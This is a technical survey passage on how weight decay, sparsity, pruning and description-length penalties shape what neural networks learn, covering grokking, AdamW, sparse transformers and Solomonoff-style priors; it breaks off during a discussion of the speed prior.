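Power and colleagues described grokking in 2022. One of their tasks was modular addition, which adds two whole numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. If that number is 113, then 100 + 50 gives 37, and there are 113², or 12,769, possible pairs. The network trains on some of the pairs and is tested on the rest. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 5 comes after 4.

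The network soon gets every training pair right but does badly on the others. Much later, without any new data, its test accuracy climbs to almost 100%. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm such a network learns. It turns each number into an angle, with 113 equal steps to a full circle, and adds the angles, so sums above 112 wrap around automatically.

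Weight decay strongly affects the delay in grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks took much longer to generalise with less decay, and never generalised without decay or some other regularisation. With enough training data, the delay vanished. Thilak and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, found that it also vanished under strong decay. Liu and colleagues (2022) produced grokking on images and film reviews by combining small data sets, weight decay and unusually large starting weights. They proposed that networks with large weights fit the data quickly but generalise badly, and that decay slowly shrinks the weights until the network generalises.

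### Memorising and general circuits

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the delay as a competition between two mechanisms, or circuits, inside the network, one that memorises the training pairs and one that carries out the general rule. Both give the right answers in training, but the loss also depends on how far the right answer's score exceeds the others, so gradient descent keeps scaling the scores up. This takes larger weights, while weight decay pushes the weights down. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores with a small weight norm, and the more efficient circuit ends up stronger.

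On this account, grokking occurs when the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation where gradient descent adjusted the strengths of two fixed tables of answers. When they made the general table less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables strengthened at the same speed, the test loss fell together with the training loss.

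Efficiency should also depend on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit has to store each additional pair, while a circuit that implements the general rule already covers it. Similarly, the description length of a table of answers grows with every entry, while that of a rule stays the same. There should therefore be a critical training set size at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

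Varma and colleagues tested this on small transformers trained to do addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on large training sets, which made them rely almost entirely on the general rule. The memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to reach a given score as the number of training examples grew, while the norm needed by the networks using the general rule did not depend on that number.

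In a second test, Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned all the pairs perfectly and continued training them on a small part of the data. When that part was below a critical size, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. As they had predicted, the critical size was the same for every strength of weight decay. They also trained 200 networks on sets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six settled at an intermediate test accuracy, which the theory allowed but did not require.

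In ungrokking, a network that has already learned the general rule returns to memorisation when it is trained further on a small enough training set, even though the rule still fits every remaining example. Weight decay therefore favours whatever fits the data at a low norm, rather than general rules or short programs as such. When the training set is small enough, a table of answers has a lower norm than the general rule.

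In 2023, Merrill and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on sparse parity, where the label is the parity of a few bits hidden among many irrelevant ones. At first, a dense subnetwork that generalises poorly dominates the predictions. As the network groks, a sparse subnetwork, with few active neurons, grows and produces the predictions that generalise.

### Drifting along the perfect fits

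The competition between circuits explains which solution wins but not the path that training takes. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, illustrates the path with a model that learns addition from a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits perfectly. Training starts at (−1, 1) and minimises

(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²).

For λ = 0.01 and very small steps, the sum of the weights approaches its final value, just under 2, at the rate e^(−4t), while the difference between the weights shrinks only as e^(−0.02t). By t = 1 the weights are close to (0, 2), which fits the example but gives 2 for 5 + 1. The difference falls to 1% of its starting value at about t = 230, when the weights are close to (1, 1) and the model can add. Halving λ doubles the time this takes.

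Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that training follows the same two phases in much more general models when λ is very small. The weights move almost as they would without decay until they reach a set of minima of the loss. After a time of order 1/λ, they begin to drift along this set in the direction that reduces the L2 norm fastest. In one experiment, a product of two matrices was trained to reconstruct a 20 by 20 table of rank three from half of its entries. By about t = 1, the product fitted the known entries but still had many large singular values. By about t = 10,000, all but three of these had decayed, and the product matched the true table. A ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons, trained on ten points, also lost most of its kinks during the drift.

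The theorem is about the weights and does not guarantee better predictions. Suppose the rule behind the example 1, 1 → 2 had been "double the second number". The early weights (0, 2) would then have been right, and the drift to (1, 1) would have made the predictions wrong whenever the two numbers differ. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) reports that the norm usually starts to fall before test accuracy rises, and argues that a falling norm is sufficient for grokking. The doubling rule shows that it isn't sufficient in general.

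The effect of weight decay on generalization depends on whether the norm it penalizes suits the target. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) studies this dependence in linear regression. With about as many features as examples, the test error falls more sharply under an L1 penalty than under an L2 penalty as the training error approaches zero, and more sharply still if few features matter. For problems with far more features than examples, the paper constructs a family of norms in which a small change of norm turns perfect recovery of the target into predictions no better than always answering zero, even though the training error stays negligible throughout.

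Deep ReLU networks can also become simpler late in training. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) discuss earlier experiments in which the number of straight pieces in the network's function dropped sharply near the training data at this stage. They prove that the representation cost limits how densely these pieces can lie around the data, so lowering the weight norm far enough must simplify the function there.

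The drift theorem does not directly cover the best-known examples of grokking. It excludes classifiers that separate their training data perfectly, because without decay their weights grow forever. It also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas Varma and colleagues used AdamW, which applies weight decay differently. Still, Musat found that updates in small networks learning modular addition aligned most closely with the predicted direction during the grokking stage.

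### Grokking while the norm rises

Grokking does not require a falling norm. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it grokked while its norm increased. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same for modular addition and subtraction with Adam. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) lists a similar finding by Golechha for MNIST digits under a modified loss.

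For classifiers, gradient descent's implicit bias can explain grokking without weight decay. The two-point classifier discussed earlier changed its answer for a new input long after fitting its training data. Its weights kept growing, but its margin was also rising, so it needed less norm per unit of output. Varma and colleagues suggest that a similar bias adds to the effect of weight decay, which would explain why grokking without decay is possible but slower.

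The network of Kumar and colleagues is harder to explain this way. It minimised squared error, which fixes the size of the outputs, so a larger norm means less output per unit of norm. Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. This seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' result, but the two may be compatible. Gradient descent on squared error stops once the loss is exactly zero, but a network can classify every training example correctly while some loss remains, and reducing that loss can still change the function. Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay to a shift from lazy training, in which the network only reweights the features it started with, to rich training, in which it learns new ones. They could lengthen or remove the delay by adjusting how lazy training was at the start.

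Manir and Rupa's *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of equal width, with different activations or regularisation, grokked at similar weight norms, although decay brought the norm down at different speeds. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), Truong, Doan and colleagues fixed the norm by rescaling the weights after every step. Their small networks grokked at every norm tested, so no threshold is required, but a norm 10% higher roughly doubled the time to grok. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect. Fixing the norm gives better evidence that it plays a causal role than a correlation would, although the paper is a recent preprint on tiny networks. The team also found that the total norm tracked grokking less closely after they added layer normalisation to a small transformer.

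### Layers that ignore the size of their weights

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a layer's values and divides them by their standard deviation. The values 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Halving the weights that produced them gives 1, 2 and 3, which normalise to the same result. If all the weights fed into such a step, dividing them by ten would cut the sum of their squares by 99% and leave the function unchanged. Every function could then be represented with a sum of squares close to zero, so the penalty could not favour one function over another.

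The size of the weights would still affect training. Let r be their L2 norm, and let g be the length of the gradient at the weights with the same direction and norm 1. Because the function depends only on the weights' direction, the gradient at norm r has length g/r and is perpendicular to the weights. A step with learning rate η therefore turns the weights by an angle of about ηg/r². Halving the norm quadruples this angle, so η/r² is an effective learning rate.

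Perpendicular steps make the weights longer, so without decay the norm grows and learning slows down. Each step adds η²g²/r² to the squared norm, while decay of strength λ removes about 2ηλr². When the two balance, the weights turn by an angle of √(2ηλ) per step regardless of g, so decay controls how fast their direction changes. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the angle is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees.

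This picture fits real networks only partly, because some of their weights don't feed into a normalisation step. In many language models, normalisation comes before each block of layers, so shrinking one matrix reduces its contribution relative to the others.

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, compared several ways of training an image network, ResNet18, on CIFAR10. Runs with different initial learning rates ended with the same weight norm and training loss, and therefore the same penalised loss. Their test errors still differed, and runs with large initial learning rates had the lowest. The penalised loss alone therefore cannot explain why the network generalises.

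D'Angelo and colleagues propose that decay works through the noise in stochastic gradient descent. Without decay, the weights of a classifier that has fitted its data can grow until the loss, and with it the noise, almost disappears. Decay prevents this growth, so with a large learning rate the noise continues to push the network towards solutions whose outputs react less to small changes in the weights. They state this as a conjecture and support it with measurements over many combinations of learning rate and decay. If they are right, decay may still favour simple functions in the volume sense, because a function that changes little when the weights change slightly tends to occupy more of weight space. The noise would produce this preference, and decay would only maintain the noise.

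### How AdamW separates decay from the gradient

Most language models train with AdamW, a version of Adam with decoupled weight decay. Adam breaks the equivalence between weight decay and an L2 penalty that holds for plain gradient descent, because it divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's contribution too, and weights with large gradients shrink less. AdamW leaves the decay out of this division:

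w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · (average gradient) / (typical gradient size).

Take two weights that both equal 1, with typical gradients of 10 and 1, a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.1. With the penalty in the loss, Adam shrinks the first weight by about 0.00001 per step and the second by about 0.0001. AdamW shrinks both by 0.0001.

AdamW therefore does not minimise the loss plus a multiple of the squared norm. In a simplified version where every weight moves by exactly η in each step, decay and gradient cancel when a weight reaches a size of 1/λ, and no weight can grow beyond that. The effect resembles a cap on the largest weight, which is consistent with Adam's bias towards a small maximum norm. In the usual Bayesian reading, an L2 penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior over the weights, but Musat (2026) notes in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that decoupled decay breaks this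 correspondence. Results about L2 representation costs thus apply to models trained with AdamW only by analogy.

### Language models with plenty of data and with little

A language model trained on each text only once has little chance to overfit. D'Angelo and colleagues found that in this setting weight decay gave no regularising benefit and was equivalent to changing the effective learning rate. It still lowered the training loss, and it stabilised training in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits.

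They conclude that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" in modern deep learning. That is too broad for small networks, as the drift results show, and later experiments with repeated text make it doubtful for language models too. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how to train when computing power is plentiful but text is scarce. They used 200 million tokens of web text and went through them several times. With the customary decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even after they had tuned the learning rate and the number of passes. When they tuned decay as well, the loss on held-out text fell steadily with model size. The best settings were:

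| Weights in the model | Weight decay | Learning rate | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 |

The larger models did best with about 30 times the usual decay. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit with 100 million training tokens. For a model with 257 million weights, the held-out loss fell from 3.88 to 3.42, which raises the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 58%. But they tuned decay, learning rate and the number of passes over the data together, so decay may not account for the whole gain.

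Another of their comparisons isolates the effect of decay better. It uses a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in randomly masked tokens. When Xu and colleagues gave this model the stronger decay and changed no other settings, its loss fell from 3.60 to 3.48. In an ordinary model with 1.4 billion weights that already had strong decay, training on masked as well as clean text lowered the loss further, from 3.347 to 3.317.

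These gains are compatible with both explanations of weight decay. A stronger penalty might steer the model away from memorising the repeated text, much as in modular addition. But for weights that feed into normalisation, the balance between steps and decay also holds under AdamW, so raising λ from 0.1 to 3.2 at the same learning rate makes the weights turn 5.7 times as far per step. Kim and colleagues had already tuned the learning rate at the usual decay without getting the same benefit, which is some evidence against a pure speed effect. Such an effect is still possible, because a learning rate 32 times higher, which would give the same turning angle, might make training unstable.

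The weight decay that suits a single model can be too strong for one whose outputs will be averaged with those of others. Kim and colleagues also averaged the outputs of several independently trained models, and found that as the number of models grew, the best results came from training each one with less decay and more passes over the data. They suggest that models that overfit more may pick up different features of the data, which the average then combines.

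There is good evidence that weight decay affects which function a small network learns. It moves the network from one perfect fit of the training data to another with a lower norm, and on modular addition with enough data, the second fit is the general rule. In image networks and in language models that see each text only once, there is better evidence that decay changes the course of training than that it selects the function. For language models trained repeatedly on scarce text, experiments with up to 1.4 billion weights have shown that strong decay improves predictions on held-out text, but this doesn't establish that the learned function is simpler.

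## Sparsity, and why a sparse network is not always a simple one

Weight decay makes weights small but rarely exactly zero. If most of a network's weights are zero, we can describe it in fewer bits and trace its connections more easily. Whether it also computes a simpler function depends on what is sparse and how much information the remaining weights carry.

### Four kinds of sparsity in one network

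Take a network with three binary inputs, one hidden layer of eight ReLU neurons and one output. Not counting biases, it has 24 weights into the hidden layer and 8 out of it. A hidden neuron can detect a single input pattern. For example, a neuron with weights 1, −1 and 1 and a bias of −1 outputs 1 for the input 101 and 0 for the other seven. The table compares five ways of setting the weights.

| What the network does | Non-zero weights | Neurons in use | Most neurons active on one input | Inputs that matter |
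|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the first bit with one neuron | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies the first bit with detectors for 100, 101, 110 and 111 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Counts the ones with one neuron | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Computes parity from the sum of the bits | 12 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Computes parity with four detectors | 16 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

A network can copy the first bit with two weights or with sixteen, and the function depends on only one input in both cases. The neuron that counts the ones has few weights, but its output depends on every input. For parity, the network with fewer weights has more neurons active at once. Sparse activations are the weakest sign of simplicity here, because a network with eight detectors can store any table of labels, even a random one, with at most one neuron active at a time.

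### Why L1 produces zeros and L2 does not

Suppose a model has two weights and the loss ½(w₁ − 3)² + ½(w₂ − 0.5)², so the best values without a penalty are 3 and 0.5. Adding different penalties moves the minimum as follows:

| Penalty | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| L2: ½(w₁² + w₂²) | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| L1: \|w₁\| + \|w₂\| | 2 | 0 |
| L0: the number of non-zero weights | 3 | 0 |

The L2 penalty pulls each weight towards zero with a force equal to the weight's size, so the pull fades as the weight shrinks. The L1 penalty pulls with a force of 1 however small the weight is. Near zero, the loss pulls the second weight away from zero with a force of only 0.5, so the L1 penalty brings that weight to exactly zero. The L0 penalty also removes the second weight, because keeping it would add 1 to the penalty and reduce the loss by only 0.125, but it leaves the first weight at its full size.

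Geometrically, weight pairs with equal L1 norm form a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, and pairs with equal L2 norm form a circle. If fitting the data requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 10, the smallest diamond that reaches this line touches it at a corner, (0, 5), while the smallest circle touches it at (2, 4).

Plain gradient steps on an L1 penalty tend to move weights back and forth across zero, so many implementations set a weight to zero whenever a step would change its sign. An L0 penalty is harder to use because its value stays the same when a non-zero weight changes slightly, so it has no useful gradient. Trying every subset of weights is not practical either, since even 32 weights have more than four billion subsets.

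Relaxations replace the count of nonzero weights with a differentiable quantity. Louizos, Welling and Kingma proposed multiplying each weight by a random gate and penalising the probability that the gate is open. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, use a related method to find which parts of a trained model a task needs. They switch each part on or off with a step function, but use the slope of a smooth curve in place of the step's slope when computing the gradient.

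L2 weight decay acts like an L1 penalty on whole neurons. We can similarly penalise all the weights that leave an input as one group, which favours functions that depend on only a few inputs.

### Pruning and top-k training

Pruning removes weights from a network after training. One procedure tested in *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) removes the smallest weights, retrains the rest with the original learning-rate schedule, and repeats both steps. The paper cites earlier work that used this method to remove 89% of the weights of ResNet56, an image network trained on CIFAR10. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or filters instead, which saves more computing time but usually harms accuracy after fewer weights have been removed.

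Training can also enforce sparsity from the start. After each optimiser step, Gao and colleagues set all but the k largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, lowering k gradually over the first half of training. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) keep the number of non-zero weights constant while repeatedly removing the smallest and adding new ones in random places. Gao and colleagues also use a similar top-k rule to make activations sparse, mostly keeping the largest quarter.

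A network may be easy to prune even if all its weights are non-zero. Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, multiplies the size of each weight by how strongly the output responds to it, and adds up the results to get R. Suppose we keep weights at random and scale up the ones we keep, so that each weight has its original value on average. A heuristic calculation suggests that keeping about R²/ε² weights is enough to hold the typical change in the output below ε. For R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 weights, whether the network started with a million or a billion. Jacot's rigorous result uses a more complicated measure, which is also a weighted L1 norm.

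### Counting the bits

Suppose k of a network's N weights are non-zero, and each of these takes one of 2^b values. There are C(N, k) ways to choose which weights are non-zero, where C(N, k) is the number of sets of k items out of N. Writing down the network therefore takes

B = log₂ C(N, k) + kb

bits, plus a few to state k. For N = 1,000,000 and k = 1,000, a plain list of positions would take about 20 bits per weight. But the order of the list doesn't matter, which reduces this to 11.4. With b = 8, the network takes about 19,400 bits, compared with 8 million if all its weights are non-zero.

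This count leads to a generalisation bound in two steps. For one function chosen before seeing the data, the probability that its error on n training examples is lower than its true error rate by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). At most 2^B networks have descriptions of B bits, so the probability that this happens for any of them is at most 2^B · e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

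t = √((B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

This is the introduction's bound for arbitrary priors, with a prior probability of 2^(−B) for each network. For a million 8-bit weights, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, allowing 20 bits to state k, the results are:

| Non-zero weights | Bits for positions | Bits for values | Largest gap between training and test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,468 | 800 | 12.6 percentage points |
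| 1,000 | 11,401 | 8,000 | 36.7 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 80,785 | 80,000 | no guarantee (above 100) |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 8,000,000 | no guarantee (above 100) |

With a million examples, the gap for 1,000 non-zero weights would shrink to 8.2 points. The guarantee applies only to the pruned and rounded network. If compression raises the training error, the bound on test error rises too.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used this kind of code for real networks. Their description lists the positions of the non-zero weights, a short codebook of allowed values, and the codebook entry for each weight. Trained networks tolerate some noise in their weights, so the bound can deduct some of the bits used to specify exact values. This gave the first meaningful guarantee for a realistic network on ImageNet. They also found that the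 more networks overfitted, the less well they compressed. This supports a link between short descriptions and generalisation, though they leave open why trained networks can be sparsely compressed.

A network can have a short description without having sparse weights. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) obtained much tighter bounds by restricting the weights to a linear subspace and rounding the coordinates within it. A few coordinates can then determine millions of non-zero weights.

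Many trained networks are only approximately sparse, with a few large weights and many tiny ones. In *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Nong and Ledent (2026) split each weight matrix into large and small weights, then count the large ones and use the size of the small ones to bound their effect. Their measure uses the sum of |w|^p over the weights, which approaches the number of non-zero weights as p goes to zero. For p = 0.1, weights of 3 and 0.5 contribute 1.12 and 0.93, so each counts as about one. For exactly sparse networks, their generalization bound grows with the square root of the number of non-zero weights, apart from a factor for depth and logarithmic terms.

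### A whole dataset in one weight

A network's bit count depends on b, the precision of each weight, but L0, L1 and L2 penalties ignore this precision. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single weight could therefore store an entire dataset.

A sparse network can memorize random labels by storing them in the binary digits of a single weight. Suppose the labels of eight training examples are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0. The weight can be the binary fraction 0.10110010, which equals 0.6953125. Doubling it gives 1.390625, and the 1 before the point is the first label. Removing that 1 and doubling again gives 0.78125, so the second label is 0. A recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every step, can repeat this until no digits remain. A longer dataset needs a more precise weight but no additional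 ones, and the weight always lies between 0 and 1, so the network's L0 count (the number of nonzero weights) and its norms stay small.

The extreme case is mainly a problem for theory, because weights on ordinary hardware have limited precision. A standard weight holds 32 bits, while the 50,000 labels of CIFAR10's training set, with ten classes, take up to about 166,000. Precision still matters in practice. If the 1,000 non-zero weights in the table had 32 bits each instead of 8, the guaranteed gap would grow from 36.7 to 54.9 percentage points. Even if all 1,000 weights were equal to 1, their positions could store 11,401 bits, which could encode a program as well as data.

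### Penalising description length

Abudy and colleagues therefore trained networks to minimise the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to write down the data using the network. The second part is the usual cross-entropy loss. For the first part, they encoded the network's neurons and connections, and wrote each weight as a fraction. The weight 1/10 gets a short code, while the smaller weight 0.02234 gets a long one because it equals 1,117/50,000.

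They compared this objective with L1 and L2 penalties by training recurrent networks to predict the next symbol in strings from six artificial languages. Training started from networks that already gave the right probabilities, so the experiment tested whether the networks would stay correct under each objective, not whether training could find a correct solution. Description length has no gradient, so they used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to many networks and keeps the better ones.

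The table gives the results when only weights and biases could change. Each number is the percentage by which the test loss exceeded the lowest possible value.

| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then equally many b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| The same, then equally many c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Matched parentheses | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
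| Matched parentheses and brackets | 0.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 | 19.5 |
| Nested sums such as ((1+1)+1) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 21.3 |
| A small fragment of English | 0.8 | 12.7 | 39.3 | 38.4 |

All the objectives did well on the two simplest languages, but the test weights each string by its probability, so mistakes on long strings barely affect the score. On the harder languages, description length did much better, and L1 did better than L2. When the algorithm could also change the architecture, description length again came closest to the optimum on every language.

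Abudy and colleagues claim that their objective selects perfect solutions over approximations, and their results mostly support this. For parentheses and brackets, however, the architecture search replaced the correct network with one that had a test loss 2% above the optimum. The new network scored better on the objective because it was 252 bits shorter and needed only 9 more bits to describe the training data. With limited data, minimising description length can favour an approximation, just as minimising a norm can.

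They also claim that the result doesn't depend on the optimisation algorithm, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. They tested gradient descent on three languages, but only with L1, L2 or no penalty. Training moved the networks away from the correct weights in every case, and both penalties gave worse test losses than training without one. However, they used only one penalty strength, λ = 1, and a weaker penalty might have done less damage. These experiments also don't show whether gradient descent on some smooth approximation of description length would keep the exact solutions.

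### Lottery tickets

In 2019, Frankle and Carbin suggested that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could have learned the task alone, an idea they called the lottery ticket hypothesis. They trained a network, pruned its smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values, and trained the resulting subnetwork. On MNIST and CIFAR10, subnetworks with less than 10–20% of the weights matched the accuracy of the full network. The same subnetworks did worse with new random starting weights.

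In later experiments, the original starting values mattered less. For larger networks, Frankle and colleagues had to reset the weights to their values from shortly after training began. Liebenwein and colleagues pruned without resetting the weights at all. Wu and colleagues' method keeps changing which weights are non-zero, so training doesn't depend on finding one lucky subnetwork at the start.

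The pattern of connections in a lottery ticket comes from a network already trained on the data. Specifying which 100,000 of a million weights to keep takes about 469,000 bits, enough to store the labels of all 50,000 CIFAR10 training images almost three times over. A ticket's small number of weights therefore understates how much it can have learned before its own training begins, although the experiments don't suggest that the pattern stores labels this way.

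### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained sparse language models to be easier to understand. The models were transformers trained on Python code, and in the sparsest ones only about 1 in 1,000 weights was non-zero. The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or a double quote.

For each task, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single neurons, and the non-zero weights between them, called edges. They fixed all other nodes at their average activations. When they instead removed the circuit's nodes and left the rest intact, performance on the task dropped sharply. At equal loss on the training text, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense ones. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9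 edges. One neuron detects quotes and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string.

The main circuit for counting nested brackets is less isolated. It has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but 283 edges connect its components to the rest of the network. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights each have an identifiable purpose, which is not true of dense models.

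With the total number of weights fixed, sparser models had smaller circuits but predicted text less well. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense one of comparable capability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Gao and colleagues found that making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both capability and interpretability. The wider network is sparser, but its description is longer. If there are four times as many positions, specifying where each non-zero weight is takes about two more bits. They point out that the larger model can represent more functions. Its circuits are easier to read partly because there are more ways to arrange the same number of connections.

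### Does sparsity change the learned function?

Depending on which inputs we compare, sparsity may change the function itself or only how the weights represent it. The single neuron and the four detectors from the earlier example both copy the first of three bits, so they agree on all eight binary inputs. But on the input (½, ½, ½), the neuron outputs ½ and the detectors output 0.

Liebenwein and colleagues compared pruned image networks with their unpruned parents. On noisy test images, a pruned network's predictions matched its parent's more often than a separately trained network's did, although the match weakened as they removed more weights. The 10% of an image's pixels that were most informative for the parent were also enough for the pruned network to classify the image confidently, but not for the separately trained one. Pruning therefore mostly preserves the function on images like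 those in training.

Greater changes in the images exposed larger differences. Liebenwein and colleagues measured how many weights they could remove before the error rose by more than half a percentage point, first on ordinary test images and then on images with added noise, blur, weather effects and similar corruptions:

| Network | Removable weights, ordinary images | Removable weights, corrupted images |
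|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 (CIFAR10) | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16 (CIFAR10) | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8 (CIFAR10) | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 85.8% | 63.6% |

These are averages, and for some kinds of noise hardly any pruning was safe. So weights that look redundant on ordinary images can affect predictions on unusual ones. Training on some of the corruptions recovered much of the loss, even on corruptions left out of training, though these were of the same broad types.

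Pruning doesn't always make a network more fragile, and the choice of which weights to remove seems to matter as much as the number. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) chose weights by comparing their gradients across different kinds of images, aiming to discard features that work for only one kind. With 60% of the weights removed, its networks stayed competitive on average with an ordinary dense network on unfamiliar kinds of images. With 80% removed, they still beat several dense methods on individual benchmarks.

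Both studies started from a trained dense network, so the sparse network was likely to compute a similar function. The evidence is less direct for networks that are sparse from the start of training. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Sparse Networks from Scratch*, found that sparse image networks learned features that were less specialised for particular classes than those of dense networks. But networks with different features can still compute the same function.

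The bracket-counting circuit that Gao and colleagues studied averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so the signal should fade in unusually long lists. The sparse model failed on such lists, and so did dense models of similar capability. Dense and sparse training seem to have produced the same flawed rule here, and sparsity made the flaw easier to find.

Wu and colleagues found a clearer effect on predictions when they trained language models repeatedly on the same text. They fitted a formula for how quickly repeated text becomes less useful, which estimates that 15 repeats help a dense model as much as about 4.3 passes through new text, and a model with half its weights at zero as much as about 6.1. The sparse model's lower loss on held-out text shows that sparse training changed the function, not just its form. But they compared models with the same number of non-zero weights,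 so the half-sparse model had twice as many weights from which training could select. It may have predicted better because it could represent more functions, rather than because it learned a simpler one.

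## How the bias compares with universal priors

Solomonoff induction makes predictions using the universal prior, which gives a program of K bits a weight of 2^(−K). No computer can carry it out exactly, but some researchers treat it as the ideal form of learning and argue that neural networks roughly approximate it.

### Predicting with every program at once

The task is to predict a sequence one bit at a time. A predictor assigns a probability to each possible next bit, and its loss is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it assigned to the actual next bit. The loss is one bit when p = 1/2 and two bits when p = 1/4. The predictor's total loss on a sequence x is log₂(1/ν(x)), where ν(x) is the product of the probabilities it assigned to the bits of x.

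Solomonoff induction averages the predictions of all programs, starting from the weights in the prior. Programs that gave a low probability to the observed bits lose weight as the sequence goes on. Call the average ξ, and take any predictor ν with a program of K bits. Then

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K) · ν(x)

1/ξ(x) ≤ 2^K · 1/ν(x)

log₂(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/ν(x)) + K.

The first line holds because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. The last line means that, on any sequence, the total loss exceeds any program's loss by at most the length of that program.

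Suppose a 10-bit program assigns a probability of 0.9 to a 1 at every step. The program starts with a weight of 1/1,024, and a fair coin has the rest. If the data are all ones, the program has just over half the weight after 12 steps, and the total log loss of their weighted average prediction is 9.1 bits higher than the program's. The difference is 9.99 bits after 20 steps and never exceeds 10.

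With a 1,000-bit program and a million predictions, the excess is at most 0.001 bits per prediction. If that program predicts the sequence perfectly, the average can make at most 1,000 wrong guesses, because each wrong guess adds at least one bit to its loss. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) gives Solomonoff's version of this bound for random data. If a program of K bits generates the data, the expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to at most K ln 2, which is about 693 for 1,000 bits. An error of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to this sum, so the expected number of errors that large is at most about 69,300, however long the sequence is.

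No computable predictor can offer the same guarantee against all computable rivals. As Ebtekar and colleagues explain, a program can run any predictor and always output the bit the predictor considers less likely. The predictor then has a loss of at least one bit at every step, while a rival that makes the opposite prediction can be right every time and takes about as long to run. Any practical version of Solomonoff induction must therefore leave some programs out.

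### Charging for running time

A program's weight in Solomonoff's prior does not depend on how long the program runs. Leonid Levin proposed a complexity measure that adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length and takes the minimum over all programs that produce the same output. Doubling a program's running time adds as much to this sum as lengthening the program by one bit.

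Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, is based on a search that runs in phases. In phase i, each program of length l ≤ i bits runs for 2^(i−l) steps. If a program produces the output in that phase, it receives the phase's weight, 2^(−i), multiplied by 2^(−l). A program that needs t steps first succeeds in phase l + log₂ t, so its total weight over all phases is about 2^(−2l)/t. This amounts to a penalty of about 2l + log₂ t bits.

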